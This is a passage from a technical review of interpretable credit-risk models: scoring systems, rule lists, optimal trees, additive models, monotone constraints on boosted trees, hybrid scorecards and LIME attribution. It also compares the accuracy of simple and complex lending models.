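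The method uses the borrowers' records only when it adds a cutting plane, so running time grows in proportion to the number of records. It grows much faster with the number of inputs. On an artificial dataset of 50,000 records and 20 inputs, a basic version of RiskSLIM took nine minutes to find a good score and 234 minutes to find the best one. An older cutting-plane method stalled on the same problem and still had a poor score after six hours. Ustun and Rudin then added shortcuts to the search and report solving many real problems in minutes.

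Credit data are still difficult for RiskSLIM. In *FasterRisk*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022) ran it on home-equity data from FICO, the company behind the most widely used US credit score. It reached their 15-minute time limit on every score with more than one input. They attributed this to the large number of inputs in the data, many closely correlated.

FasterRisk gives up the proof of optimality for speed. It adds one input at a time, keeping the ten best partial models at each step, with coefficients that are still fractions. It then swaps individual inputs for others and saves the models that fit nearly as well. Finally, it multiplies each model's coefficients by a range of constants before rounding them. In the toy score, multiplying by about 4.17 turns 0.9, 1.2 and 0.5 into 3.75, 5 and 2.08, which round to 4, 5 and 2. Those integers keep the original proportions far better than the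 1, 1 and 0 produced by rounding directly. The reader still adds small whole numbers, and only the table that converts the total into a probability changes.

FasterRisk finishes within minutes and returns a collection of scores. Liu and colleagues present this as a benefit because an expert can pick the score that makes the most sense. It also means that the data often support more than one set of reasons. Two equally accurate scores may use different inputs, so the explanation a refused applicant gets could depend on which score the lender chose.

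### Rule lists and trees

A rule list is a series of if-then statements, and the first one that fits a case determines the prediction. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) introduced the CORELS solver and tried it on records of people charged with crimes in Broward County, Florida. The resulting list predicts a new offense within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no new offense for everyone else.

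CORELS minimizes the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01 per rule, it keeps a rule only if the rule corrects the predictions for at least 1 percent of the records. The one-sentence summary of the toy lender's decisions can be written as a list of two rules, which has a total penalty of 0.02.

The solver builds lists from the top. If an early rule misclassifies a borrower, later rules can't correct the mistake because the borrower never reaches them. So no list that begins the same way can have a lower total than the mistakes so far plus the penalty for the rules used. If that total is worse than that of the best complete list found so far, the solver discards all of those lists at once. When two beginnings contain the same rules in a different order, it keeps only the better one.

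With 100 candidate rules, there are about 9 billion possible lists of up to five rules, and with 200 there are more than 300 billion. CORELS makes the search feasible by discarding most of these lists without examining them. On datasets with hundreds of candidate rules and thousands of records, it usually found the best list in seconds and proved it was the best within about ten minutes.

Ordinary decision-tree programs are greedy, meaning they choose the best first question, then the best question within each branch, without revising earlier choices. Optimal-tree solvers score the whole tree by its errors plus a penalty for each leaf, or end point. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) cites an average accuracy gap of one to two percentage points between greedy and optimal trees.

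Tu and Fan (2026), in *Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction*, calculate how the search grows in the worst case. A solver may have to consider every group of borrowers that up to D answers can define, and with q yes-or-no inputs the number of groups grows roughly as (2q)^D. For trees three questions deep, 100 inputs make about 1.3 million groups and 1,000 make about 1.3 billion. At five questions deep, 100 inputs make about 2.5 billion. Inputs accumulate quickly because a solver that needs yes-or-no inputs has to turn utilization into several questions, such as "above 30 percent?" and "above 50 percent?". Brita, van der Linden and Demirović (2025), in *Optimal Classification Trees for Continuous Feature Data Using Dynamic Programming with Branch-and-Bound*, report that most leading methods do not get beyond a depth of three. Many methods therefore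 use only a few coarse thresholds.

Newer solvers save time by searching less thoroughly where it matters least. Babbar and colleagues search exhaustively near the top of the tree and greedily near the leaves, where a poor question affects few borrowers. Their programs run more than 100 times faster than earlier optimal solvers with little loss of performance. Tu and Fan restrict the search to a small set of promising inputs, merge the records of borrowers who match on those inputs, and then revise the set. Their solver can prove that a tree is the best for the current set of inputs, but a tree that uses other inputs might be better.

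A lender does this work once, when it trains the model. Scoring an applicant afterwards only means adding a few numbers or answering a few questions. The more serious drawback for lending is that a rule list or a small tree sorts applicants into only a few groups. CORELS optimizes yes-or-no answers, so a lender that wanted to tighten its standards slightly would have to train a new list, whereas with a scorecard it could raise the cutoff.

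### Sums of curves

An additive model keeps the scorecard's addition but replaces the bins with a separate curve for each input. Many versions also allow terms for pairs of inputs:

f = β0 + Σ fj(xj) + Σ fjk(xj, xk)

Here β0 is a constant, fj is the curve for input j, and fjk is a grid of values for inputs j and k together. The toy score has this form. Each curve has two values, such as 0 and 0.9 for utilization, and its single grid contains 0.8 where utilization is high and a payment was late. An additive model with one pairwise term can match those boosted trees exactly.

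Microsoft Research's Explainable Boosting Machine fits such a model with small trees. Each tree uses only one input, whereas a tree in an ordinary boosted model can use several. As Schwartz and colleagues describe it, the program fits a small tree on utilization to the current errors, adds a small fraction of the result to the model and updates the errors. It repeats this for late payments, file age and each remaining input, then begins another round. Training may take as many as ten thousand rounds. Because each step is small, the order of the inputs matters little.

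At the end, the program adds up the trees for each input, such as utilization, to get one curve per input. It can then look for pairs of inputs that explain some of the remaining errors and fit a grid for each pair in a similar way. It also trains several copies on different subsamples and averages them, which smooths out chance patterns in the data. Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, measured average training times of about four minutes on a census income dataset and nearly eight on a card fraud dataset, with the default settings. Scoring is fast because the finished model is a set of lookup tables.

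Neural additive models (Agarwal et al., *Neural Additive Models*, 2020) use a small neural network for each input instead of trees. The networks train together, and the model adds up their outputs. People can't interpret the weights inside each network, but they don't need to, because a network with one input can be drawn as a curve that fully describes what it does.

With pairwise terms, the same model can be written with different curves. A second version of the toy score could add 1.3 for high utilization and 1.6 for a late payment, and subtract 0.4 if only one of them is present. The totals would match the original, so it would be the same model, but the utilization curve would show an effect of 1.3 instead of 0.9. The software has to use a fixed convention for dividing effects between curves and grids, and the reader has to know what it is.

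### The asthma curve

The best-known argument for additive models comes from medicine. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The model learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, although doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

The pattern in the data was real because hospitals had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment made them less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to treat at home, it would have sent away people who needed urgent care. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem, because the asthma patients in those records had also received intensive care.

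Researchers had met this pattern in the 1990s, when a program that learned rules from pneumonia records produced the rule that asthma lowers risk. They had also trained a more accurate neural network, but they decided against using it on patients because it had probably learned the same thing about asthma and they could not tell what else it had learned. Doctors can check an additive model's curves one by one and correct or remove any that would be dangerous to act on.

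A lender's records could contain the same kind of problem. Suppose loan officers had always required a guarantor from applicants with short credit histories. Those applicants might have defaulted less often than others, and a model trained on their loans would treat a short history as a good sign. A validator could see this in the model's curve for length of credit history, but would have to know about the guarantors to understand why the pattern was misleading.

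### The FICO challenge model

In 2018 FICO held a public competition for explainable credit models. It released about 10,000 anonymized applications for home-equity credit lines, with 23 inputs from credit bureau files. Entrants had to predict which customers would fall at least 90 days behind within two years, and explain both their model and its individual predictions.

*A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes an entry that won the FICO Recognition Award. The model groups its 23 inputs into ten subscales of one to four related inputs, each with its own small scorecard. One subscale, for example, contains the ages of the oldest and newest accounts and the average account age.

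The points come from a series of thresholds. For example, higher values of an input called the external risk estimate mean lower risk. An applicant gets 0.782 points for an estimate below 64, another 0.748 for being below 71, 0.595 for being below 76 and 0.768 for being below 81. A constant of -1.094 is added for everyone whose estimate is known. An applicant with an estimate of 33 is below all four thresholds and gets 1.799 points in total, while one with an estimate of 75 is below only the last two and gets 0.269. Since training does not allow negative points at any threshold, a higher estimate can never raise the predicted risk.

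The model adds a constant to each group's total and converts the result from log odds to a probability of default based on that group alone. A second layer multiplies each of the ten probabilities by a weight that cannot be negative, adds the products and another constant, and converts the sum in the same way to get the final risk.

The second layer lets a loan officer read ten intermediate risks instead of a long column of points, but it makes the model slightly more complicated than a sum of curves. A group's probability cannot exceed 1, so another late payment adds little once the delinquency group is close to that limit. The effect of one input therefore depends on the others in its group, although a reader can still follow every step.

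For one sample applicant with an estimated risk of 95.2 percent, delinquency and length of credit history were the groups that contributed most. Chen and colleagues list two factors from each. The two for credit history are an average account age of 48 months or less and one of 69 months or less, which is the same fact at two thresholds. A lender writing a refusal letter would have to merge them, or use two of the roughly four reasons it can usefully give to say the same thing.

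A much simpler entry won first place in the competition's empirical evaluation. *AI Explainability 360* (2021) describes it as two rules with three conditions each. FICO showed its data scientists the explanations without the predictions, asked them to work out the predictions, and graded the entries 70 percent on their accuracy and 30 percent on their speed. This kind of test favors very short models. It does not measure how finely a model ranks applicants, and lenders need a fine ranking to set a cutoff.

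### Correlated, numerous and engineered inputs

All of these models become harder to interpret when inputs overlap. Suppose the toy lender recorded late payments twice, once from its own files and once from the credit bureau, and the two records always agreed. Their effects must total 1.2, but the model could split that total in any way, such as 1.2 and 0, 0.6 and 0.6, or 2.0 and -0.8, and make the same predictions. With the last split, one record of a late payment would appear to make an applicant safer.

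How the points are divided can change the reasons given in a refusal letter. If the points for a late payment are split evenly between two places on the scorecard, the applicant loses 17 points in each instead of 35 in one. High utilization, at 26 points, then looks like the main reason for the refusal. Every applicant's assessment is unchanged, but a validator who read every number on the scorecard could still draw the wrong conclusion.

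Training methods differ in how they divide an effect between two inputs that carry the same information. A method that penalizes each input it uses tends to keep one and drop the other. The Explainable Boosting Machine fits each in turn and tends to share the effect between them. Poretschkin's automated procedure removes any input when the others explain more than 90 percent of its variation, so milder overlaps remain. Grouping related inputs, as Chen and colleagues did, helps because the total for a group is more reliable than its division among the members.

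Additive models also become harder to read in full as they grow. A model with 300 inputs has 300 curves and 44,850 possible pairs of inputs. A validator could check any one of them but could hardly keep them all in mind. Schwartz and colleagues addressed this by reducing the number of inputs. They trained boosted trees on data from the lending platform Lending Club and ranked the inputs by Shapley values, which divide a model's score among its inputs. They then fitted an Explainable Boosting Machine to the top ten, 88.5 percent fewer than they started with, and report performance comparable to that of the full boosted-tree model. They used the post-hoc Shapley values only to choose the inputs, so the reasons for a decision come entirely from the smaller model.

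A model with few inputs can still be hard to understand if one of them is the result of a complicated calculation. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), an earlier account of the two-layer model, stresses that each of the 23 inputs in the FICO data is itself interpretable. But Chen and colleagues describe the external risk estimate as a consolidated version of other risk markers, which makes it a kind of credit score. A reader can see exactly how many points an estimate of 33 adds to the risk, but not why the applicant's estimate is 33. Lenders can create the same problem themselves by adding a complex model's output to a scorecard as another characteristic, which would leave every line readable without telling a refused applicant what had gone wrong.

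## How much accuracy is lost by simplifying or constraining a model

Published estimates of the accuracy a lender loses by choosing a readable model range from zero to about 0.06 AUC. Much of that variation probably comes from which readable model the researchers tried, what inputs they had and how they held out test data. A lender can instead constrain its boosted trees, which usually reduces accuracy only slightly but leaves a model that nobody can read in full.

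### The argument that simple models can keep up

Rudin argued that when data come in columns with clear meanings, as credit files do, complex methods often predict no better than much simpler ones once someone has prepared the inputs well. Credit data are also noisy, because some borrowers default due to layoffs, illnesses or divorces that happen after the lender decides. The application contains no record of those events, so making a model more complex may improve its accuracy very little.

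Another part of the argument concerns the number of good models. Suppose L(f) is the average error of a model f, and L* is the lowest error that any model achieves. For a small tolerance ε, the Rashomon set contains every model for which

L(f) ≤ L* + ε

The Rashomon set is named after a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The statistician Leo Breiman borrowed the name for models that fit the same data equally well in different ways. Rudin argues that this set is often large, and that a large set is likely to include a model people can read. She reasons that complicated models usually have simpler models close to them, much as a coarse staircase can follow a smooth curve. If many models close to the best one also predict well, some of the simple ones probably do too.

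The argument does not guarantee a simple model for any particular dataset, so a lender has to look for one and may not find it. Whether a simple model counts as equally accurate also depends on the tolerance. A researcher might treat two models as equally good if their AUCs differ by 0.01, but a large lender could lose a significant amount of money on that difference.

Whether a simpler model loses accuracy also depends on the error measure. Removing the extra 0.8 from the toy score leaves the eight kinds of applicant in the same order. The simpler formula therefore has the same AUC and, by that measure, belongs in the Rashomon set even with a tolerance of zero, but its predicted probabilities are clearly worse.

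Rudin's best-known example is the short rule list that CORELS produced from the Broward County records. It uses only three inputs but predicts new offenses about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that may use more than 130. This is good evidence that a secret model with many inputs need not be better. It is weaker evidence about lending, because a model that only predicts yes or no can match another model's accuracy without ranking people as finely.

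In its developers' tests on credit data from the FICO competition, the two-layer model predicted about as well as the black-box models they tried. However, FICO's inputs were already condensed, and one of them resembled a credit score.

Rudin also expected readable models to improve over time. Developers who can see what a model has learned can find mistakes in the data, as the doctors did with asthma, and correct them before training the next version. Benchmarks don't measure this benefit because each method is usually trained only once, on the same fixed inputs.

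### The case for complex models

Many credit researchers consider it settled that complex models predict better. In 2015, Lessmann and colleagues compared 41 methods on eight retail credit datasets and found that ensembles, which combine many models, were the most accurate, according to Koklev (2025) in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* puts the advantage at 0.03 to 0.05 AUC. The benchmark is now mainly of historical interest because it predates the Explainable Boosting Machine and did not settle how well newer readable models perform.

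FinRegLab explains that a more flexible model might help because logistic regression makes rigid assumptions about how inputs relate to risk. To work around this, lenders often divide customers into a few groups and build a scorecard for each. Boosted trees can make many more such divisions. They can find patterns in small groups of borrowers that a single formula would average away, and can handle far more inputs.

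Banks may also need less capital, the money regulators require them to keep available to absorb losses. Banks with approved internal models calculate part of that requirement from predicted default rates. Schwartz and colleagues cite estimates that machine learning could reduce it by 12.4 to 17 percent.

One of the largest recent gaps comes from Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, who used 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe. About 15 percent of the applicants defaulted within twelve months. Logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.734 and a neural network 0.792. Other comparisons found anything from a similar gap to almost none:

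| Study | Borrowers | Logistic regression | Complex model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcarva | Southern European digital lender | 0.734 | 0.792 (neural network) | 0.058 |
| *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring* | Taiwanese credit card holders | 0.719 | 0.775 (boosted trees) | 0.056 |
| FinRegLab | US borrowers with new accounts | 0.865 | 0.883 (boosted trees) | 0.018 |
| Schwartz and colleagues | Lending Club | 0.665 | 0.669 (boosted trees) | 0.003 |

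In Alcarva's data, the neural network was more accurate than logistic regression, but its approval rates were less equal across groups. The usual measure of this disparity is the disparate-impact ratio, the approval rate of a disadvantaged group divided by that of everyone else. The ratio was already low for logistic regression, at 0.67, and fell to 0.58 for the neural network. Alcarva tried several ways of reducing the disparity. One, which penalizes a model if its output reveals the applicant's group, produced an AUC of 0.765 and a ratio of 0.84. Both figures are better than those of the unadjusted logistic regression, so a lender may not have to choose between accuracy and more equal approval rates.

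### What a gap of 0.018 is worth

FinRegLab's comparison is the most useful for a US lender because it used full credit bureau records and a carefully built traditional model. Its data covered 424,546 people who opened a credit account between April 2018 and March 2019, about 2.3 percent of whom defaulted within a year. FinRegLab set aside 107,789 borrowers from three separate months for the final test.

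The traditional model was a set of five logistic regressions, one for each group of customers, such as those with a past bankruptcy or serious delinquency. The boosted-tree model had 1,414 trees, each up to seven questions deep. The gap of 0.018 means the boosted trees would correctly rank about 18 more of every 1,000 pairs of borrowers.

FinRegLab then simulated a cautious lender that approves anyone with a predicted default risk of 3 percent or less. It weighted the test sample to resemble new credit accounts nationwide. The lender approved 65.2 percent of the sample using the logistic model and 2.5 percentage points more using the boosted trees. With the boosted trees, it also approved at least 9 percent fewer of the people who later defaulted.

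The following example expresses this in dollars, using invented but plausible amounts. Suppose a lender receives 100,000 applications, earns $200 on each repaid loan and loses $5,000 on each default. Suppose also that every approved applicant takes the loan, and that 1 percent of those approved by the logistic model default.

- The logistic model approves about 65,200 people, of whom about 650 default.
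- The boosted trees approve about 2,500 more people but about 60 fewer defaulters, which saves about $300,000.
- The lender therefore gains about 2,560 customers who repay, worth about $510,000.

The total is about $800,000. A lender with 5,000 applications would gain about $40,000 under the same assumptions, which might not cover the extra cost of building and validating the model. The same gap in AUC can therefore justify a complex model at a large bank but not at a credit union with identical customers.

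The effect of higher accuracy on approvals and defaults depends on the lender's risk cutoff. FinRegLab also simulated lenders that accept default risks of up to 5 or 7 percent, as near-prime and subprime lenders might. At these cutoffs, the boosted trees' advantage in approvals shrank or turned negative, but the trees reduced the number of approved defaulters by even more. FinRegLab also notes that the model with the higher AUC is not always more profitable. A card company that earns most of its money from customers who carry a balance might prefer the model that best separates near-prime borrowers, even if its overall AUC is lower.

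Everyone in the simulation's data had obtained credit from some lender, so the simulation cannot show how either model would treat people whom every lender had turned down.

### Choosing a stronger readable model

Logistic regression is the traditional choice of interpretable model, but it is often not the most accurate one. Schwartz and colleagues trained three models on Lending Club loans made up to July 2015 and tested them on loans from August 2015 to December 2018. The Explainable Boosting Machine, an additive model, had the highest AUC at 0.6744, compared with 0.6687 for boosted trees and 0.6653 for logistic regression.

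Schwartz and colleagues wanted to simplify a complex model rather than find the best one, so they did not tune the boosted trees extensively. Their result therefore doesn't show that additive models generally perform better. But with only 20 of the original 87 inputs, the additive model reached 0.672, higher than the boosted trees with all 87.

Adding terms for up to nine pairs of inputs improved the additive model's F1 score by at most 0.4 percent. (F1 combines the share of defaults that a model catches with the share of its default predictions that prove correct.) One of the pairs was hard to defend because it implied that small loans to high earners were riskier than large loans to low earners. A validator who noticed this could have removed every pair with very little loss in F1.

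Results outside credit are similar. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2025), Kruschel and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning models on twenty tabular datasets. They tuned every model extensively and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability.

The three largest gaps in the table above come from comparisons that did not include an additive model. They measure how much accuracy a lender loses by using logistic regression, and the loss from using the best readable model could be much smaller. How much smaller depends on the patterns behind the boosted trees' advantage. An additive model can match curved effects and interactions between selected pairs of inputs, but not a pattern that needs three or more inputs at once. FinRegLab's logistic models already had separate versions for different groups of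 customers and curved effects for some inputs, so it is hard to guess how much of the 0.018 gap an additive model would recover.

### How boosted trees obey a monotone constraint

A lender can also keep boosted trees and use monotone constraints to rule out behavior that makes no economic sense, such as treating a small rise in income as a sign of higher risk. Unconstrained trees may learn this from chance patterns in the training data. The lender would struggle to defend it to a validator, and an applicant would find it absurd as a reason for refusal.

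Suppose the lender requires that estimated risk never fall as utilization rises. In XGBoost and a similar program, LightGBM, training works roughly like this:

1. Whenever the program considers splitting borrowers by utilization, it calculates the value it would give each side. If the side with higher utilization would get the lower risk, the program rejects the split.
2. If the split is acceptable, the program sets a limit between the two values, typically halfway. With 0.10 for low utilization and 0.50 for high utilization, the limit is 0.30.
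3. All later splits have to respect that limit. No group on the low-utilization side can get more than 0.30, and no group on the other side can get less.

Without the limit, later questions could break the rule. Suppose the next question on the low-utilization side is about late payments, and borrowers with a late payment would get an estimated risk of 0.60. One of these borrowers could then lower the estimate to 0.50 by running up the card balance. The limit prevents this by capping that group's estimate at 0.30.

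The same limit can reduce accuracy, since 0.60 may have been the better estimate for borrowers with a late payment. Later trees can recover part of the loss. The combined score cannot fall as utilization rises if every tree follows the rule. Koklev notes that a third program, CatBoost, instead enforces the rule by adjusting the values of its trees after each round.

The toy score rises with each mark in every combination, so constraints on all three inputs would not change it, and the extra 0.8 for high utilization and a late payment would remain. Such constraints guarantee the direction of an effect, but its size can still depend on the rest of the file in ways that nobody can see by inspecting the model.

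### What the constraint costs

Koklev measured the loss of accuracy on five public datasets with all three programs. Each constrained model had the same inputs, training records and test records as its unconstrained counterpart, and Koklev searched the same range of settings for both. The constraints applied only to inputs whose effect has a clear economic direction, such as payment delays or the debt-to-income ratio.

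The reported loss in accuracy is the percentage by which AUC falls, so a 2.9 percent loss would take a model's AUC from 0.900 to about 0.874. The results also include the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of default and the outcome (1 for a default, 0 otherwise). A higher score means worse predictions.

| Dataset | Training records | Inputs constrained | Fall in AUC | Average rise in Brier score |
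|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.0 to 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.1 to 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 0.8 to 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Polish company bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.0 to 2.9% | 12.9% |
| German consumer credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | -0.5 to 1.1% | 0.9% |

Constraints barely reduced accuracy on the two largest datasets. Koklev suggests that the loss becomes large when a lender constrains many inputs and has relatively few records, as in the Polish data. That explanation is plausible but rests mainly on one dataset, which covers companies rather than consumers. AUC alone is not enough to assess the loss because it measures only ranking. In the Polish data, constraints made the ranking of companies slightly worse but the predicted probabilities much worse, and banks use those probabilities to set prices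 and capital.

The German results are too imprecise to be very informative. Koklev had only 300 test records, and the 95 percent interval for XGBoost runs from a gain of 1.0 percent to a loss of 3.2 percent. Many models appear equally good on small public datasets like this one, partly because a few hundred borrowers are too few to detect a difference that would matter to a lender with millions.

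Koklev also reversed every constraint, so that, for example, the model had to treat a higher income as riskier. The average loss of AUC in XGBoost rose from 0.9 percent to 8.6 percent. On Give Me Some Credit, it rose from 0.2 percent to 21.2 percent. The correct constraints therefore reduced AUC only slightly because they agreed with the data, not because the programs had compensated for them. A validator could run the same test on a lender's constraints without reading the trees.

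On the Taiwanese data, boosted trees beat logistic regression by 0.056 AUC in the hybrid scoring study. Koklev's constraints lowered the AUC of boosted trees by about 1.1 percent on the same data, or about 0.009 for a model that starts at 0.775. As a rough estimate, if the two results carry over, a constrained model would keep about five-sixths of the advantage over logistic regression. Most of that advantage would then be consistent with ordinary expectations about whether each input should raise or lower the score.

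### Who gains and who loses

A constraint can change individual scores even when it has little effect on overall accuracy. Alonso-Robisco, Carbo and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained machine learning models for credit default prediction*, compared XGBoost with and without constraints on Lending Club data. The constraints pulled predictions toward the average, so risky borrowers looked safer and safe ones riskier. Predicted risk fell more for borrowers who later defaulted than for those who repaid, which would explain the loss of accuracy.

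*Rethinking AI in Credit Decision-Making*, an article by de Haro Rodríguez and Alonso on the same research, reports a loss "in the second decimal". That sounds larger than the loss Koklev found on Lending Club, which was at most 0.1 percent. Koklev constrained only three of eight inputs, so a different choice of inputs and constraints may explain the difference.

De Haro Rodríguez and Alonso add that the borrowers whose estimated risk rose were often young people with higher incomes. Alonso-Robisco and colleagues concluded that the constraints would not, in principle, harm access to credit, but that depends partly on the lender's cutoff. If a lender refuses applicants whose risk is well above average, pulling scores toward the average means it will approve some of them. A lender that accepts only very safe borrowers could end up refusing some of its safest applicants, because their estimated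 risk would now be too high. In either case, the lender should reset its cutoff after adding constraints.

### Adding trees to a scorecard

Hybrid models start from logistic regression and add some of the patterns that decision trees can find. One example, penalized logistic tree regression from Schwartz and colleagues, turns small decision trees into extra lines for a scorecard. Its penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero, so the final model can be short.

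In the toy case, a two-split tree might begin with late payments and then ask about utilization. It would supply a new input V, equal to 1 for an applicant who has high utilization but no recent late payment. The regression could then reproduce the boosted trees exactly:

f = -3.0 + 1.7U + 1.2L + 0.5Y - 0.8V

An applicant with high utilization alone gets -3.0 + 1.7 - 0.8 = -2.1, as before, and one who also has a late payment gets -0.1. The predictions are identical, but high utilization now appears to add 1.7 instead of 0.9, and a separate term subtracts 0.8 for people who have paid on time. A reader has to combine the two coefficients to see the effect of high utilization for those people. On the Lending Club data, this kind of model was less accurate than both the boosted trees and the additive model.

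Another kind of hybrid keeps the scorecard unchanged and trains boosted trees to correct its errors. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring* describes one that adds a correction to the probability from logistic regression. The correction gets more weight when that probability is uncertain, meaning near 50 percent. On the Taiwanese data, the hybrid's AUC was 0.776, which matched that of boosted trees within the margin of error.

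The model also reports how much of each prediction comes from the readable part:

ρ = regression estimate / (regression estimate + size of the correction)

The researchers call a prediction fully interpretable if ρ is at least 0.9 and driven by machine learning if ρ is below 0.7. Only 6.3 percent of the Taiwanese predictions were fully interpretable, and 65.1 percent were driven by machine learning. The hybrid therefore matched the accuracy of boosted trees by relying on them in most cases.

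The ratio also depends heavily on the borrower's risk. With a regression estimate of 60 percent and a correction of 3 points, ρ is 60/63, or about 0.95. With an estimate of 5 percent and the same correction, it is 5/8, or about 0.63. Predictions for risky applicants therefore tend to be more readable, which helps a lender that must explain its refusals. But the correction can still decide the case when the ratio is high. Suppose the cutoff is 20 percent, the regression estimate is 19 percent and the correction adds 2 points. The ratio is about 0.90, which counts as fully interpretable, yet the applicant is refused only because of the correction.

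The researchers also tested the hybrid on survey data from Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda, where the models predicted whether a person had a bank account. The AUC was 0.854 for logistic regression, 0.869 for the hybrid and 0.873 for boosted trees, but these figures do not measure accuracy on loans. The results also show that predictions can be more opaque for some groups than for others. The share of predictions below 0.7 was 32 percentage points higher for people with no more than a primary education than for those with more schooling.

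### Pretrained models for tables

Boosted trees may not remain the most accurate alternative. TabPFN is a neural network trained in advance on millions of artificial tables. A lender gives it a table of past borrowers and a new applicant's details, and it predicts the applicant's outcome without further training. Hollmann and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, reported that TabPFN beat well-tuned conventional methods, including boosted trees, on datasets of up to 10,000 records.

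Pretrained networks matter for the argument about simple models because those models have looked most competitive on small datasets. Boosted trees trained on a thousand borrowers have little data to learn from, whereas a pretrained network has already learned patterns common in tabular data. The network is also much harder to interpret than boosted trees, because it is large and processes the past borrowers' records for every prediction. Small lenders could gain the most accuracy from pretrained networks but usually have the fewest people to validate them.

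### How inputs and test periods affect the gap

Public datasets can understate the accuracy gap between simple and complex models. Many contain only a few inputs, some of which already summarize a lot of information. Koklev's version of the Lending Club data has eight inputs, one of which is the borrower's FICO score. That score already reflects many of the patterns in the bureau file, so boosted trees have less room to improve on a simpler model.

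FinRegLab built models for the same borrowers from different inputs. Switching from logistic regression to boosted trees raised AUC by about 0.017 when the inputs were detailed bureau records and bank account data, but by only about 0.002 when a ready-made credit score replaced the bureau records. A researcher with only the second dataset might have concluded that complex models were hardly worth using.

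Using fewer inputs can also reduce accuracy. FinRegLab found that dropping the least predictive inputs generally made its boosted trees perform worse on new data. Schwartz and colleagues found little benefit beyond ten inputs on Lending Club data, but their 87 columns included yes-or-no indicators for the borrower's state, the purpose of the loan and similar categories. Removing the column for a particular state loses much less than removing a distinct measure of payment history.

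A supporter of simple models could reply that well-prepared inputs are a legitimate way to close the accuracy gap. If a lender can summarize a credit file in a few clear measures and add them up, it doesn't need a complex model. This works when people can understand the measures, but not when one of them is itself a credit score.

The gap FinRegLab found could also be larger than a lender would see in practice. FinRegLab let the boosted trees use as many inputs as they could, to find out how well they could predict. Many banks restrict the number of inputs. FinRegLab also did not run all the validation and compliance tests that a lender would run before using the model, and some inputs might fail them.

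The choice of test borrowers can exaggerate the gap as well. In a random split, the training and test borrowers come from the same period. Suppose a lender ran a promotion one spring that attracted unusually reliable customers with short credit files. A flexible model could learn that pattern, and its test results would improve because some of the test borrowers responded to the same promotion, but the pattern would be useless the following year. A simple model is less able to learn such details, so its accuracy would fall less when conditions change.

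FinRegLab tested its models on borrowers from July 2018, November 2018 and March 2019, and trained them on the months around those dates, because the pandemic had disrupted repayment in the later period it wanted to use. It acknowledges that this tends to produce higher accuracy figures than testing on a later period would. Schwartz and colleagues did test on later loans and found a gap of only 0.003. But their data also had simpler inputs, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from timing. A lender with several years of records could find out by training both models on the oldest loans and measuring the gap in each later quarter.

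## Attributing a complex model's score to its inputs

A lender that uses boosted trees needs a separate procedure to find out which inputs led to a refusal. The usual choice is an attribution method, which gives each input a number for its contribution to one applicant's score. The method changes some of the applicant's inputs, runs the altered records through the model and summarizes how the score moves, so it doesn't have to examine the trees. Methods differ in which altered records they use and how they combine the results, so two of them can produce different contributions for the same applicant and model.

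### LIME: a simple formula for similar applicants

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?* It replaces the complex model with a linear formula that only has to work for records similar to the applicant's:

1. Create a large number of altered copies of the applicant's record, called neighbors, by changing some of the inputs at random.
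2. Score each neighbor with the complex model.
3. Give each neighbor a weight of exp(-D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the applicant and the width σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
4. Pick a few inputs and find the linear formula in those inputs with the smallest weighted squared error. Its coefficients are the attribution.

The toy lender has only eight possible applicants, so the fit can include each of them once. Let D² be the number of marks on which a neighbor differs from the refused applicant, who has all three. The formula has no term for the extra 0.8 that utilization and a late payment add together, so the fit has to put it into their separate coefficients:

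| Width σ | Weight of a neighbor one mark away | Late payment | Utilization | Young file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 1.00 | 1.60 | 1.30 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 1.78 | 1.48 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 1.99 | 1.69 | 0.50 |

In the widest neighborhood, each of the two coefficients includes half of the 0.8. In the narrowest, the fit mostly reflects what happens when one mark changes. Removing either the late payment or the high utilization eliminates the whole 0.8, so each coefficient includes nearly all of it. Together with the young file's coefficient, they then add up to almost 4.2, although the refused applicant's score is only 3.4 above that of someone with no marks.

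The width matters more if LIME explains the decision, coded as 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval. With the widest neighborhood, LIME gives 0.75 to the late payment and 0.25 to each of the other marks. With σ at 0.5, it gives almost exactly 1 to the late payment and 0.02 to each of the others, because the lender would still refuse this applicant if only the utilization or only the file age changed. The applicant's record doesn't determine which width is right.

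Ribeiro and colleagues warned that if the model is highly non-linear even close to the applicant, there may be no linear formula that represents it faithfully. They suggested measuring how well the formula fits the neighbors and showing the result to the user.

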